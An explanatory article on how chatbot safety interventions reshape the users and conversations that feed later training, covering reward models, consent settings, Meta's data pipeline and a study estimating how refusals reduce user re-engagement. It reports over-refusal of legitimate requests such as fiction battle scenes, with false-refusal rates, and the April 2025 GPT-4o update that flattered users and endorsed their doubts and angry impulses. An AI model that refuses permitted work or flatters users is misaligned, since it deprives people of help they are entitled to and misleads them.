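# How safety interventions change the users who supply a chatbot's training data

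## How a chatbot's users supply its training data

Companies that run AI chatbots use safety interventions, which are measures that limit what users can do in order to reduce harm. The chatbot declines some requests, software screens out others, and the company may close accounts, limit what minors can discuss or withdraw a feature. Some of these companies also train new models on their users' stored conversations and ratings, so an intervention that drives some users away or changes what the rest ask for can change the next model's training data. How much this matters depends on how the company trains its models, which users it loses, and whether it wanted to keep them.

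In an undated post on OpenAI's community forum, *Changes in ChatGPT's Content Generation Capabilities*, a novelist who had spent a year on a medieval fantasy described using ChatGPT to flesh out battle scenes and get past writer's block. The novelist said the chatbot had since stopped helping with scenes that involved violence, blamed new guidelines, and asked other users whether there was a way to work within them and what other tools they would recommend.

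Suppose the novelist then switched to one of those other tools. From that day OpenAI's logs would contain no more of this person's battle scenes: no requests for a cavalry charge, no second attempts with a note that the first was too tame, no thumbs-up for the version that worked. If the company trained a model on those logs, the people who stayed would supply all the evidence about what a good reply looks like, and fewer of them would be writing about wars. The next model might write a flatter battle, or decline more readily, which would give the next novelist a reason to leave too. (Whether such a loop really builds up over repeated rounds of training is a separate question, and the answer isn't obvious.)

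One step in this process is visible in public chat logs. In *RAW*, a study of how users react when a model declines, Kireyev (2026) found two conversations with the open model Vicuna-13b that began with an identical request for a gangster's speech, "a little more violent". The user stopped when the model declined in one conversation and carried on when it complied in the other. This is a small-scale example of the novelist's situation, but a single pair proves nothing, since one user may have been more patient than the other.

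The general question is how much a safety intervention changes the next model by changing who uses the chatbot, what they ask of it, or what data the developer keeps. This is hard to answer, in large part because nobody ever builds the model that the developer would have trained without the intervention.

### From text predictor to chatbot

In pretraining, developers train a language model on an enormous body of writing, mostly from the web, to predict each next word or fragment of a word. The model then needs further training, called post-training, to become a chatbot. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on post-training, gives the example of a pretrained model that had to continue the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model named George W. Bush, then went on to executive orders, gambling law and the rights of plant breeders.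 A model with post-training answered in two sentences and stopped. Developers use people's ratings in post-training.

Post-training usually begins with supervised examples. The developer collects good replies to many kinds of requests and trains the model to reproduce them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's examples as ideal responses written by humans or existing models.

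Writing an ideal reply is hard, though, and many requests have no single ideal reply. Picking the better of two replies is far easier, so developers also gather preference data, meaning records of which reply a person liked better or whether they liked a single reply. A preferred reply may still be poor, because the person only judged it better than the alternative they were shown.

From these records the developer trains a second model, the reward model, which reads a prompt and a reply and outputs a single number. The usual method rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons. The probability that a person prefers reply A to reply B is the logistic function of the difference between their scores:

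$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the two scores, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%, a one-point lead gives about 73%, and a two-point lead gives about 88%. Only the gap between scores matters, so adding ten to every score leaves the probabilities the same.

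For each comparison in the dataset, the reward model incurs a penalty of $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$, which is large when it has scored the rejected reply well above the chosen one. Training adjusts the model to lower the average penalty. After the novelist leaves, the comparisons they would have made are missing from this average, so nothing pushes the scores of battle scenes towards what novelists like. The reward model still scores battle scenes, but it extrapolates from other people's judgments of other text.

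In the last step, the chatbot writes replies to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes the high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. Users can influence this step through their ratings, which shape the scores, and through their prompts, which the chatbot is trained on if the developer draws on its logs.

Some skills depend much less on anyone's taste. In mathematics and much of programming, a developer can check answers automatically and reward the correct ones. No such check exists for a battle scene or a tactful reply to someone in distress, and safety interventions often affect requests like these.

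### Who writes the prompts and the ratings

Prompts and ratings come from three places, the first of which is paid annotators. According to Lambert, professional workforces produce the datasets for the most popular models. A developer signs a contract with a data company, writes detailed instructions and receives comparisons in weekly batches. A deal worth about $500,000 counts as small. Annotators assigned to compare battle scenes will keep doing so even if half the novelists on the public site have given up. But paid work can miss the range of things people want when nobody is instructing them.

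Users supply training data when they press thumbs-up or thumbs-down, choose between two side-by-side replies, or continue the conversation. Whether they send another message at all (re-engagement) is also a signal. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), which proposes training directly on conversations, found such data more diverse than existing preference datasets. The paper treats users' follow-up messages as feedback. After the fifth turn, about 83% of user messages were new attempts at the same request with some correction or comment attached. Only people who stay past the fifth turn contribute these later messages, and a user who quits after one refusal contributes a prompt but no follow-up.

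OpenAI's experience in April 2025 is evidence that these signals can affect a finished model. An update to GPT-4o, then one of the models behind ChatGPT, added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a further reward signal, alongside several other changes. The updated model flattered people and endorsed their doubts and angry impulses, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. The company's early judgement was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift. Meta was more cautious with its social chatbots. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports that Meta's engineers judged live-user signals too biased to optimise against directly and used them only as additional scores for ranking candidate replies.

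The third source is other language models, which can invent prompts, write replies and judge them at a fraction of the cost of people. Lambert reports that synthetic data have largely replaced human data for supervised examples, while leading developers still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. Synthetic data can also depend on users, because a model that generates new prompts often starts from seed examples, which a developer may take from its user logs.

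The problem grows with a developer's reliance on live users. A company that buys all its comparisons and never uses its logs may still lose customers by refusing acceptable requests (over-refusal), but its training data stay much the same. If a company trains on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and follow-up messages, losing users can change its data at every step. Most developers presumably fall between these two cases, and they seldom publish the mix. Before a launch, OpenAI also tries a candidate model on a small number of users and looks at their ratings and usage. That test leaves out people who have already left, which can affect the evaluation even if none of the results go into training.

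### What an intervention changes

A refusal is the lightest intervention, since the user can reword the request and try again. A content filter is separate software that blocks or flags a prompt or a reply, and it may do so unevenly. Penn Engineering's *Censoring Creativity* describes 2024 research in which ChatGPT was more likely to rate film and television scripts as violent when they described disability or mental illness. The researchers wanted further work before relying on that pattern. A developer can also end a conversation, and OpenAI's rules now allow it to do so when a chat is fixated on violence, according to Rijo (2026) in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*.

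Unlike a ban, an age limit leaves the user's account in place but restricts what it can do. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) describes a model that estimates from usage patterns whether someone is under 18. If the estimate is that they are, ChatGPT reduces graphic violence and violent role play, among other things. If the estimate is uncertain, the user gets the restricted version by default. Adults can be restricted by mistake, even after using the adult version, and OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* explains how they can regain access with a selfie or an identity document. OpenAI has since tightened the limits for teenagers. *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms* (Chen, 2026) reports that the newest limits apply even to a question that "appears harmless".

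The bluntest safety intervention is to close a feature. Character.AI, a platform where people talk with customisable characters, announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chat for everyone under 18, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025). Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, dates the closure to 25 November.

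Any of these can alter the data in three ways:

- **Who is present.** Banned users go at once. Others drift off, and attrition covers both those who leave the platform and those who cease to be active on it.
- **What they ask.** The novelist might stay, take the battles elsewhere and use the chatbot only for dialogue and place names.
- **What the developer records and keeps.** A filter that blocks a prompt before the model answers leaves no reply for anyone to rate. The public release of WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations, omits those that moderation software flagged, so Kireyev worked from a restricted version that retains them. Users can also opt out of training, and parents can do it for a teenager's account.

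Composition effects and behaviour effects are easy to confuse, because a developer usually watches averages. Imagine a platform with 100 users who all rate equally often. Eighty of them ask everyday questions and approve of 90% of the replies. The other 20 write violent fiction, meet constant refusals and approve of 40%. The average approval rate is 80%. If all 20 writers leave, approval rises to 90%, although nobody is any happier. This is a composition effect, since the average changed because different people are present. Suppose instead that the writers stay, but give up on battle scenes, ask everyday questions and approve of 90% of the replies. The average again rises to 90%, but this is a behaviour effect, since the same people are acting differently. A developer who sees only the average can't tell which happened. To learn what novelists need, the developer would have to find the lost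 writers in the first case, but could ask people who still use the platform in the second.

### Missing people and missing cases

Both versions of the platform now have a selection effect, which is a difference between the people or conversations in a dataset and those it is meant to represent, caused by how they came to be in it. A restaurant that surveys its diners about the menu has the same problem if vegetarians have stopped coming because they found nothing to eat. The diners who remain all say they like the steak. If a few vegetarians still come, the owner can make up for the absent ones by counting each remaining vegetarian's answers several times, which is the idea behind weighting. This doesn't work if no vegetarians come, because the survey then has no vegetarian answers to count.

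Overlap is the condition that every kind of case being studied has some chance of appearing in the data. A restaurant that never serves fish, for example, can't learn from its diners' plates whether they would finish it. To measure how refusals affect users, Kireyev needed the probability of a refusal to be strictly between 0 and 1 for any given kind of prompt, so that refused prompts could be compared with similar answered ones. Llama-2-13b-chat, an open model from Meta, came close to violating this condition. It refused 68% of the prompts that a moderation tool had scored as at all risky, and for nearly half of them the estimated chance of refusal exceeded 90%. That left too few comparable answered prompts for a precise estimate. The stricter and more consistent a model's refusals are, the harder it is to measure their effect on users from the model's own logs.

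A chatbot's users are a selected group even before any intervention. Those in Kireyev's logs leaned towards enthusiasts and testers. A change in the population isn't necessarily a fault, because a dataset is skewed only relative to the people it is meant to represent, and a developer may have excellent reasons to leave some people out. If a ban removes someone who was using a chatbot to groom children, that person's ratings shouldn't be used in the next reward model, and a correction that restored them would do harm. Kireyev makes the related point that any loss of users caused by refusals has to be weighed against the harm the refusals prevented.

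The harder cases are sensitive-topic users, people whose requests often touch a safety policy for legitimate or harmful reasons. They include the novelist and someone who wants real instructions for violence and calls them fiction. An intervention aimed at the second person will sometimes affect the novelist too. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports that the company banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. That is about 11% of the appeals and less than 0.4% of the bans. Neither figure is an error rate, because some people banned by mistake will have opened an account with another service instead of appealing.

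## Tracing which users and conversations reach the training set

A developer can begin to find out how its interventions affect its data by counting the people or conversations that drop out at each stage. There are seven stages between wanting to use a chatbot and having a conversation in the next model's training set. The last column of the table lists reasonable guesses, and a developer would need the records in the middle column to test them.

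| Stage | What to log | Who or what it probably thins |
|---|---|---|
| Getting an account | Sign-ups refused or abandoned, with the reason; bans and appeals | People in unsupported countries, minors, adults unwilling to prove their age |
| Staying | Date last active, and any intervention shortly before it | People who met repeated refusals or lost a feature |
| Asking | Each returning user's mix of topics, before and after an intervention | Violent fiction, drugs, sex, self-harm |
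| Consenting to training use | The setting, when it changed, the type of account | People with private or unpublished material; business users |
| Passing safety and privacy filters | Removals by rule, topic and language, with a random sample for human review | Sensitive-topic users; people who write about their own lives |
| Giving feedback | Ratings per reply, by topic and by turn | Quiet users and those who quit early |
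| Being sampled | Each topic's share before and after every sampling step | Repeated requests; prompts the model answers badly |

The novelist could drop out at any of these points. They might refuse to show an identity document, give up on the chatbot, or use it only for dialogue. They might switch off training use to protect an unpublished manuscript. A filter might discard a battle scene they had agreed to share. If the scene got through, they might never rate it, or the sampling software might skip it because it resembled someone else's. Only some of these losses have anything to do with safety. A novelist worried about a manuscript, for example, would have opted out even without a safety intervention, so the developer needs counts from before the intervention as well as after it.

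### How pass rates combine

A pass rate is the share of users reaching a stage who get through it. The following example uses invented numbers and covers only three of the stages. A platform has 900 ordinary users and 100 sensitive-topic users, and each user contributes one conversation.

| | Pass rates (ordinary, sensitive-topic) | Ordinary users left | Sensitive-topic users left | Sensitive-topic share |
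|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 900 | 100 | 10.0% |
| Staying | 0.9, 0.7 | 810 | 70 | 8.0% |
| Consent | 0.7, 0.5 | 567 | 35 | 5.8% |
| Filters | 0.99, 0.6 | 561 | 21 | 3.6% |

No single stage looks drastic, yet sensitive-topic users fall from a tenth of the platform to about a twenty-eighth of the data. The arithmetic is easiest to follow in odds, meaning the number of sensitive-topic users for each ordinary one:

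$$\frac{21}{561.3} = \frac{100}{900} \times \frac{0.7}{0.9} \times \frac{0.5}{0.7} \times \frac{0.6}{0.99}$$

Each stage multiplies the odds by the ratio of the two groups' pass rates, which is about 0.78 for staying, 0.71 for consent and 0.61 for filters. The filters have the lowest ratio, so they change the mix most in this case. If both groups passed the filters at 0.99, sensitive-topic users would make up 5.8% of the data. Their share would be 5.0% if consent rates were equal instead, and 4.6% if staying rates were.

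To find which stage changes the mix of users, a team has to compare pass rates by group. Ranking the stages by total losses would give the wrong answer. The team would look at the filters last because they remove only about 20 conversations, while 278 people do not consent and 120 leave.

If a team computes the consent rate over all accounts, including those of people who have already left, it can't multiply that rate by the other rates. The team should also group users by their behaviour before the intervention, not by what they ask now. Otherwise, a novelist who gives up on battle scenes and asks only for place names would move into the ordinary group, and the team would not count the loss.

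The trace should count topics as well as people. If a user who discusses sensitive topics has ten conversations and the filters remove four, those four will mostly be the sensitive ones. A novelist would still count as present in the training data even if it contained none of their battle scenes.

### Accounts, activity and topics

Some people drop out before they send a first prompt. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) refers to a separate policy on supported regions. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* says that since July 2026 the company may ask consumers to confirm their age or identity. The check can involve an identity document, a photo or video, and a template of the person's facial geometry, according to details reproduced by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms. Adults who discuss drugs or sex with a chatbot may be especially reluctant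 to link their face to their account. This is a guess, but a developer could test it by recording how many people it asked, how many completed the check, and what each group used to talk about.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) allows the company to warn people it suspects of a violation, or to throttle, limit, suspend or terminate their access. A log that records only terminations will omit a person who got a warning and stopped using the chatbot a week later, so it should include the date of every intervention and the date each account was last active. Those dates alone won't show that an intervention caused someone to leave, because people leave chatbots for many reasons. The developer also has to compare these users with similar users who had no intervention.

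Asking is the hardest stage to log because a request that someone decides not to make leaves no trace. The best substitute is to track whether returning users' mix of topics shifts. On a platform where people build their own characters, the developer can also count the characters it rejects under its safety rules. *CharacterFlywheel* describes how Meta's system automatically rejects a new character that fails any required safety rule and sends ambiguous cases to human reviewers. The conversations people would have had with a rejected character never take place, so conversation filters have no record of them.

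### Consent and its exceptions

The consent stage depends on a company's terms, which change. Under an earlier policy, Anthropic trained on a consumer's chats only if the user had opted in or reported the material, or the company had flagged the conversation for review. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) announced different terms on 28 August 2025 for new or resumed chats and coding sessions on its Free, Pro and Max plans. The company later moved the effective date from 28 September to 8 October, after which existing users had to make a selection to keep using Claude.

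The announcement described this as a choice to allow training. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, described it as a move from opt-in to opt-out, and Tom's Guide's *Your Claude chats are being used to train AI* reported that the setting was on by default. The default strongly affects who supplies the data, because opt-in includes only people who made an effort to join, while opt-out includes everyone except those who made an effort to leave. People with sensitive things to discuss have more reason to opt out.

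The wording in force since 8 July 2026, as ConductAtlas reproduces it, keeps the opt-out and its two exceptions. Even after a user opts out, Anthropic "will use" conversations it has flagged for safety review and material the user has explicitly reported, for example through feedback.

Anthropic's documents don't make entirely clear which models are trained on flagged chats. *Is my data used for model training?* mentions improving the detection of policy violations and training models for the company's Safeguards team. The July policy adds AI safety research to the purposes, and Anthropic's policy for people who don't use its services lists flagged conversations among its training sources without limiting their use to safety tools. Anthropic most likely uses flagged chats mainly to train the software that detects violations, but the wording doesn't rule out other uses.

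Suppose someone opts out and has 200 conversations in a year, of which Anthropic flags three and the user rates two. Under these exceptions, only those five can reach training, so the company can't train on this person's everyday conversations alongside the three it flagged.

On the invented platform, 243 ordinary users and 35 sensitive-topic users opted out at the consent stage. Suppose safety review flags conversations at the same rates as the filters remove them, 1% for ordinary users and 40% for sensitive-topic users. The people who opted out would then supply about two flagged conversations from ordinary users and 14 from sensitive-topic users. Sensitive-topic users make up 3.6% of the main dataset but would account for about 85% of these flagged conversations. If the main dataset trains the chatbot and the flagged conversations train a detector, the chatbot learns very little from sensitive-topic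 users, and the detector learns only from their most suspicious conversations.

Anthropic argued in its announcement that taking part would make its detection systems "less likely to flag harmless conversations". Flagged chats can help with that if someone reviews them and marks the harmless ones, but they include only what the existing detector picked out. A better detector also needs harmful conversations that the existing one missed and delicate ones that it correctly let through. The company gets neither from people who opted out, unless they happened to rate the conversation.

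OpenAI's terms differ in what the company may still train on after a user opts out. OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* explains that training use is on by default for Free, Plus and Pro accounts, and that users can switch it off. If they later press thumbs-up or thumbs-down, OpenAI may train on the whole conversation, according to both that page and its *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Neither page lists a general exception for flagged chats, but there is a narrower one for Trusted Access, a set of programmes that support more sensitive work. In sessions under one of these programmes, Daybreak, OpenAI may use content from a personal account even with the setting off, to strengthen its safeguards against cyber misuse. This lets OpenAI keep some data from security specialists, whose share of the training data might otherwise be reduced by opt-outs and filters.

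Google's equivalent is a setting called Keep Activity. When it is on, Google trains generative models on saved activity, according to its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026). When it is off, Google keeps chats for 72 hours and doesn't use them to improve its AI models unless the user submits feedback. Google then also collects the user's chats from the last 24 hours, so one complaint about a refusal could bring in unrelated conversations. Even with the setting off, Google still uses chats to protect itself, its users and the public, with some human review. The setting also doesn't control whether Google anonymises chats and uses the resulting data to improve its services.

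All three companies also let people keep individual conversations out of training. Anthropic doesn't use incognito chats to improve Claude, and OpenAI and Google don't train on temporary chats. Someone who leaves training use on may still use a private chat to ask about a sexually transmitted infection, so the developer would get training data from that user but not on that topic. Logging the topics of private chats would defeat their purpose, so developers should record little more than the total number of these chats.

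By default, OpenAI doesn't train on content from its Business, Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare workspaces or from its API, which other companies use to build on its models. Anthropic's 2025 change also excluded its work, government, education and API services. So if a nurse asks about lethal doses through a hospital's account, the conversation is left out of the training data by default, while the same question from someone with a personal account is included unless they opt out. Such questions may therefore look less professional, and perhaps more worrying, in the consumer logs than they are across all of a company's users.

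Developers have little time to measure this stage. Anthropic keeps chats for five years if the user allows training and for 30 days if not, and Google keeps chats from users who opt out for 72 hours. A developer must count the topics in opted-out chats before deleting them, and should keep only the totals. According to Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?*, the company also separates chats from the user's ID before using them. This protects privacy, but afterwards nobody can tell whether fifty battle scenes came from fifty novelists or from one. Where privacy rules permit, attaching a coarse group label before that step would preserve enough information to calculate the pass rates.

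### Filters and sampling at Meta

Meta's *CharacterFlywheel* documents the later stages in some detail. It covers 15 generations of the model behind Meta's social characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta tested the first seven before the public launch in July 2024 and deployed the other eight afterwards. Live traffic is far too large to use in full, so Meta reduces it in three steps.

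Meta first applies strict safety and privacy filters. It then converts the remaining conversations into embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts of similar meaning close together, and removes prompts that are too close to one another. Finally, it uses stratified sampling, which sorts conversations into categories and draws a set amount from each. No character may account for more than 3% of the conversations, however popular, and at least 10% must be first turns, because first impressions matter. Meta also monitors language, region, conversation length, difficulty and the user's purpose, and matches the sample to either the original traffic or chosen targets.

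A conversation can go through safety checks more than once. During a live chat, the system rejects prompts and replies it classes as unsafe. Classifiers run again when Meta samples traffic for training. The privacy checks use models and fixed rules to look for high-risk identifiers, so that nothing identifying a person or organisation reaches annotators or training. The paper doesn't report what share of traffic these checks remove or how the removals divide by topic, which are the two figures an inventory needs most. Privacy filters could also remove more conversations from some groups of users than from others, since someone asking for help with a violent partner is more likely to include names and addresses than someone writing a fantasy story.

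Sampling comes last, so it can't restore people who have already left or a kind of conversation that the filters removed entirely. Pruning near-duplicates reduces the number of routine requests and so raises the share of unusual ones. But if a person rewords a refused request five times, pruning would probably remove most of those attempts too.

Two further steps select prompts by how well the models answer them. For its supervised examples, Meta generates several replies to each prompt and keeps the best only if its reward score clears a threshold, so a prompt with only poor replies drops out. For reinforcement learning, Meta wanted difficult prompts and first chose those with the lowest average scores. This brought in four times too many romantic and role-play prompts, because long conversations score lower whatever their quality. Meta switched to prompts whose replies vary widely in score.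 This rule is generally sensible, but it would tend to leave out the requests a model refuses most consistently, because those refusals will be much alike and probably get similar scores.

Meta checks directly for false refusals. It always asks its annotators, who read the character's description, the conversation so far and the latest reply, whether that reply is a false refusal. It also uses a language model to estimate the false-refusal rate of each version. On user traffic, the appendix shows the rate falling from 48.8% in September 2024 to 14.9% in February 2025, then rising to 20.4% in March, but the main text describes a fall from over 20% to under 5%. The appendix is probably more reliable, since its figures for internal traffic (19.6% to 14.6%) match the 25.5% improvement that the main text reports.

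This is a large improvement, and annotators who correct false refusals help train the next model to comply. But the prompts in the check come from curated traffic, so they have already passed the filters, and the people who wrote them were still using the product. If Meta refreshed the prompts between versions, part of the improvement could come from a change in the mix of prompts. Testing every version on the same prompts, saved before the intervention, would rule this out.

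### What ratings leave out

Relying on users' own feedback reduces the data further, because most replies get none. Meta experimented with models that predict what a user will do after a reply, such as continuing the conversation within ten minutes, reacting with a Love or thumbs-up emoji, or writing a comment. In a small study, the predictions for continuing and for thumbs-up agreed well with Meta's main reward model, but Meta did not train the chatbot directly on these predictions because of several biases.

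Users often rate the final answer but not the clarifying question before it, so the models trained on thumbs ratings came to score long replies above clarifying questions. People also tend to press thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when thanks and goodbyes are common, which rewards flattery. The models' scores also depended too much on the mood of earlier turns and too little on the latest reply.

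The bias that matters most for sensitive-topic users is that the balance of positive and negative ratings differs greatly between purposes, such as romantic role play and image generation. A model can predict ratings quite well by recognising the purpose and ignoring the quality of the reply. On the platform described earlier, writers of violent fiction approved of 40% of replies and everyone else approved of 90%. A model trained on those ratings could learn to give violent fiction a low score, regardless of who writes it or how well. A reply that steered the story away from violence might then score higher than a well-written battle scene, because it looked more like the conversations of users who approved of more replies.

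A reward model rated replies from Meta's twelfth version higher than its predecessor's 70.7% of the time on user traffic but only 43.7% of the time on internal traffic, and in a live test engagement depth fell by 2.9%. *CharacterFlywheel* attributes this to overfitting to the user traffic on which the reward model was trained. Meta now treats a wide gap between the two percentages as a warning. Other developers could use the same comparison to look for signs that refusals have driven users away. Paid testers don't leave when the chatbot refuses their requests, so a model that pleases only the remaining users may do noticeably worse with the testers.

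When a user quits after a refusal, a system like Meta's does record one label, which says that they didn't continue within ten minutes. It records the same label for a user who got what they wanted and closed the app.

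## Measuring how users react to refusals

A developer can't tell why any one user stopped writing after a refusal, but it can compare how often users send another message after a refusal and after an answer. This comparison is easy to run but often badly wrong, because models refuse some kinds of request far more than others, and the people who send those requests tend to stop early even when the model answers.

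Comparing refused users directly with answered users can produce a large error, as an invented example shows. Suppose a model receives 100 risky requests and 100 mild ones. Whether or not the model refuses, 10% of people with risky requests and 40% of people with mild ones send a second message. The model refuses 80 of the risky requests and 10 of the mild ones. Of the 90 people refused, 12 (13%) send a second message, compared with 38 (35%) of the 110 people answered. The raw gap is 21 percentage points, even though the refusals had no effect.

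Kireyev found a raw gap of the same size for Koala-13b, an early open chatbot. After adjustment for what people had asked, the gap shrank to 3 points, too small to distinguish from zero. But a developer can't simply discount the raw figure, because adjustment sometimes moves the estimate toward a larger loss. In the raw data for GPT-4o-mini, users who sent risky prompts were 2 points more likely to continue after a refusal. The adjusted estimate was a loss of about 5 points, though the margin of error again included zero.

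The cleanest solution would be an experiment in which the chatbot refuses or answers at random, but the developer would have to answer requests that its own policy prohibits answering. A company that builds its product on another firm's model usually can't change the model's refusals. Kireyev's method, RAW, instead relies on an incidental feature of how chatbots work.

### Comparing near-identical prompts

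A chatbot normally picks its words partly at random, so it can refuse a prompt once and answer the same prompt another time. Ten conversations in WildChat began with the same request to GPT-4-Turbo, for an episode of a series based on the film *Encanto* in which one character hypnotises her cousin into acting like a dog. The model refused nine times and complied once. Because the wording was identical, the difference was probably due to chance.

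Kireyev looked for this kind of variation in 354,127 English conversations with 15 models. The conversations came from WildChat and from LMSYS-Chat-1M, which was collected on a public site where people try out different models. Some models appear in more than one dataset, so there were 19 model-dataset pairs.

Kireyev used a language model to classify whether the chatbot's first reply in each conversation was a refusal, and measured re-engagement as the outcome. Each opening prompt was represented by an embedding of 1,024 numbers and a risk score from OpenAI's moderation tool. Kireyev kept only prompts with a risk score above 0.01, because harmless prompts score almost zero and refusals are concentrated above that level.

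The simplest way to use these records is to pair each refused prompt with an answered one of similar risk. This can produce absurd pairs, such as a refused request for Python code "to destroy world" matched with an exam question about a facial nerve. When Kireyev also required the prompts to have similar embeddings, the pairs made much more sense, but there were far fewer of them (for Vicuna-13b, 61 pairs from 537 refusals).

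The main estimate therefore uses every conversation. It requires two predictions made from the prompt alone: the chance that the user would carry on after an answer, and the chance that the model would refuse. For each refused conversation, the calculation compares the first prediction with what the user did. If the predicted chance of carrying on was 29% and the user stopped, that conversation counts as a loss of 0.29.

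The predictions may be wrong, so the calculation also checks them against the answered conversations, where the truth is known. It gives most weight to answered prompts that the model was likely to refuse, because those most resemble the refused ones. If users with such prompts carry on less often than predicted, the estimated loss comes down accordingly. In symbols:

$$\hat\tau = \frac{1}{n_R}\left[\sum_{\text{refused}}\bigl(Y_i-\hat m(X_i)\bigr)\;-\sum_{\text{answered}}\frac{\hat e(X_i)}{1-\hat e(X_i)}\bigl(Y_i-\hat m(X_i)\bigr)\right]$$

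Here $n_R$ is the number of refused conversations, and $Y_i$ is 1 if the user carried on and 0 if not. $X_i$ describes the prompt, $\hat m(X_i)$ is the predicted chance that the user carries on after an answer, and $\hat e(X_i)$ is the predicted chance of a refusal. The result $\hat\tau$ is the average effect of refusals on re-engagement among refused conversations.

For example, in one refused *Encanto* conversation, the prediction was 0.293 and the user stopped, which adds −0.293 to the sum in brackets. In an answered one, the prediction was 0.371 and the user also stopped. The chance of a refusal was 0.497, so the weight is 0.497/0.503, or about 0.99, and the conversation adds +0.37. Across tens of thousands of conversations, these corrections remove the part of the gap that comes from the prompts.

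Statisticians call this estimator doubly robust because only one of the two sets of predictions has to be right. If $\hat m$ is right, the errors on answered conversations average out to zero and the correction disappears. If $\hat m$ is wrong but $\hat e$ is right, weighting gives the answered conversations the same mix of prompts as the refused ones, so the correction cancels the error in $\hat m$. The guarantee holds only in large samples, and it fails if both sets of predictions are poor. Kireyev trained the models on four-fifths of the conversations at a time and applied them to the remaining fifth, so that no model made predictions for conversations it was trained on.

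### How much re-engagement a refusal costs

Thirteen of the 19 pairings had enough data for a precise estimate. Seven showed a statistically significant loss of roughly 3 to 17 points. In the table, "risky" means a WildChat sample selected for risky prompts, and "general" means a sample of ordinary traffic from which Kireyev analysed the risky prompts. The expected rates and relative losses follow from figures in Kireyev's appendix on labelling errors.

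| Model and sample | Expected to carry on if answered | Loss after a refusal, in points (95% interval) | Loss relative to expected rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 (WildChat, risky) | 34% | 17.4 (6.5 to 28.3) | 51% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, November 2023 (WildChat, risky) | 28% | 13.4 (7.1 to 19.7) | 49% |
| Vicuna-33b (LMSYS) | 30% | 11.9 (7.7 to 16.0) | 40% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, January 2024 (WildChat, risky) | 31% | 9.8 (4.9 to 14.8) | 32% |
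| GPT-4o (WildChat, general) | 18% | 7.6 (2.7 to 12.6) | 42% |
| Vicuna-13b (LMSYS) | 30% | 7.1 (1.4 to 12.7) | 24% |
| GPT-4o (WildChat, risky) | 10% | 2.9 (1.5 to 4.4) | 29% |

These effects are large for the users who are refused. With the first two GPT-4 releases, a refusal roughly halved the chance that the user would write again.

The remaining six pairings showed no distinguishable effect, but refusals may still have done harm in some of them. For GPT-4.1-mini, the estimated loss was 0.2 points with a very narrow interval, but the same appendix figures imply that under 2% of those users would have continued even after an answer, so refusals could hardly lower that share. For GPT-4o-mini on risky prompts, the interval runs from a loss of 11.5 points to a gain of 1.8, so a serious loss can't be ruled out. Refusals most plausibly had no effect for Llama-13b, the only model in the group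 without post-training, where the estimate was a gain of 0.3 points. However, using a second refusal judge gave a small but statistically significant loss for that model.

Across the three GPT-4 releases, the loss falls from 17.4 to 13.4 to 9.8 points, but this doesn't establish that OpenAI learned to refuse more gracefully. The releases served different users in different months, and they refused different things. On the riskiest prompts, the refusal rate rose from 11% to 42% and then fell to 26%. The intervals also overlap heavily, and the earliest and latest estimates differ by only about 1.2 standard errors, which could easily be chance.

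A similar caution applies to the GPT-4o results. Refusals reduced the share of users who carried on by 7.6 percentage points in general traffic and 2.9 in risky traffic. But fewer users in the risky sample would have carried on anyway (10% against 18%), so the relative reductions are closer together, at 42% for general traffic and 29% for risky traffic. The gap between the two estimates is about 1.8 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Kireyev takes the gap as evidence that the effect of a refusal depends partly on who the users are, since the model was the same. That is plausible, and a good reason for developers to measure their own users instead of relying on a published number.

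All of these estimates assume that no hidden cause affects both the refusal and the user's next move. A prompt might contain a jailbreak phrase (wording designed to get round the model's rules) that the embedding doesn't capture but that makes the model more likely to refuse. If people who use such phrases also tend to give up quickly, the estimates would wrongly attribute their departure to the refusal. Kireyev therefore calculated how strong a hidden cause would have to be to overturn the results from matched pairs. In six of the 13 pairings, it would have to more than triple the odds of a refusal for one member of a pair relative to the other.

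That is reassuring for four of the seven significant losses, including the March 2023 GPT-4, where the figure is 6.3. It is less reassuring for the other two pairings that pass, Koala-13b and GPT-4o-mini on general traffic, because their pairs were matched by risk score alone. That crude method matched topics as different as the facial nerve and the destruction of the world, and even a strong result on this test doesn't correct for poor matching.

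Labelling errors seem a smaller worry. When Kireyev replaced the main judge with WildGuard, an open model for detecting refusals, the three GPT-4 releases still showed losses of 13.8, 11.8 and 6.8 points, but Vicuna-13b's loss fell to 1.8 points and was no longer significant.

A lost follow-up may not mean that the platform lost a user. In the three largest WildChat samples, 77% to 84% of the closely matched pairs joined two conversations from the same IP address. In one pair, somebody asked GPT-4-Turbo the same yes-or-no question about a Second World War game twice in a month, dropped the conversation where the model refused and continued the other. If this person opened a new chat after the refusal and tried again, RAW counts a lost follow-up even though the user stayed. Repeat submissions don't explain the losses for the two GPT-4-Turbo releases, which did not shrink when Kireyev paired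 only different users. But those users could also have started a new chat after a refusal.

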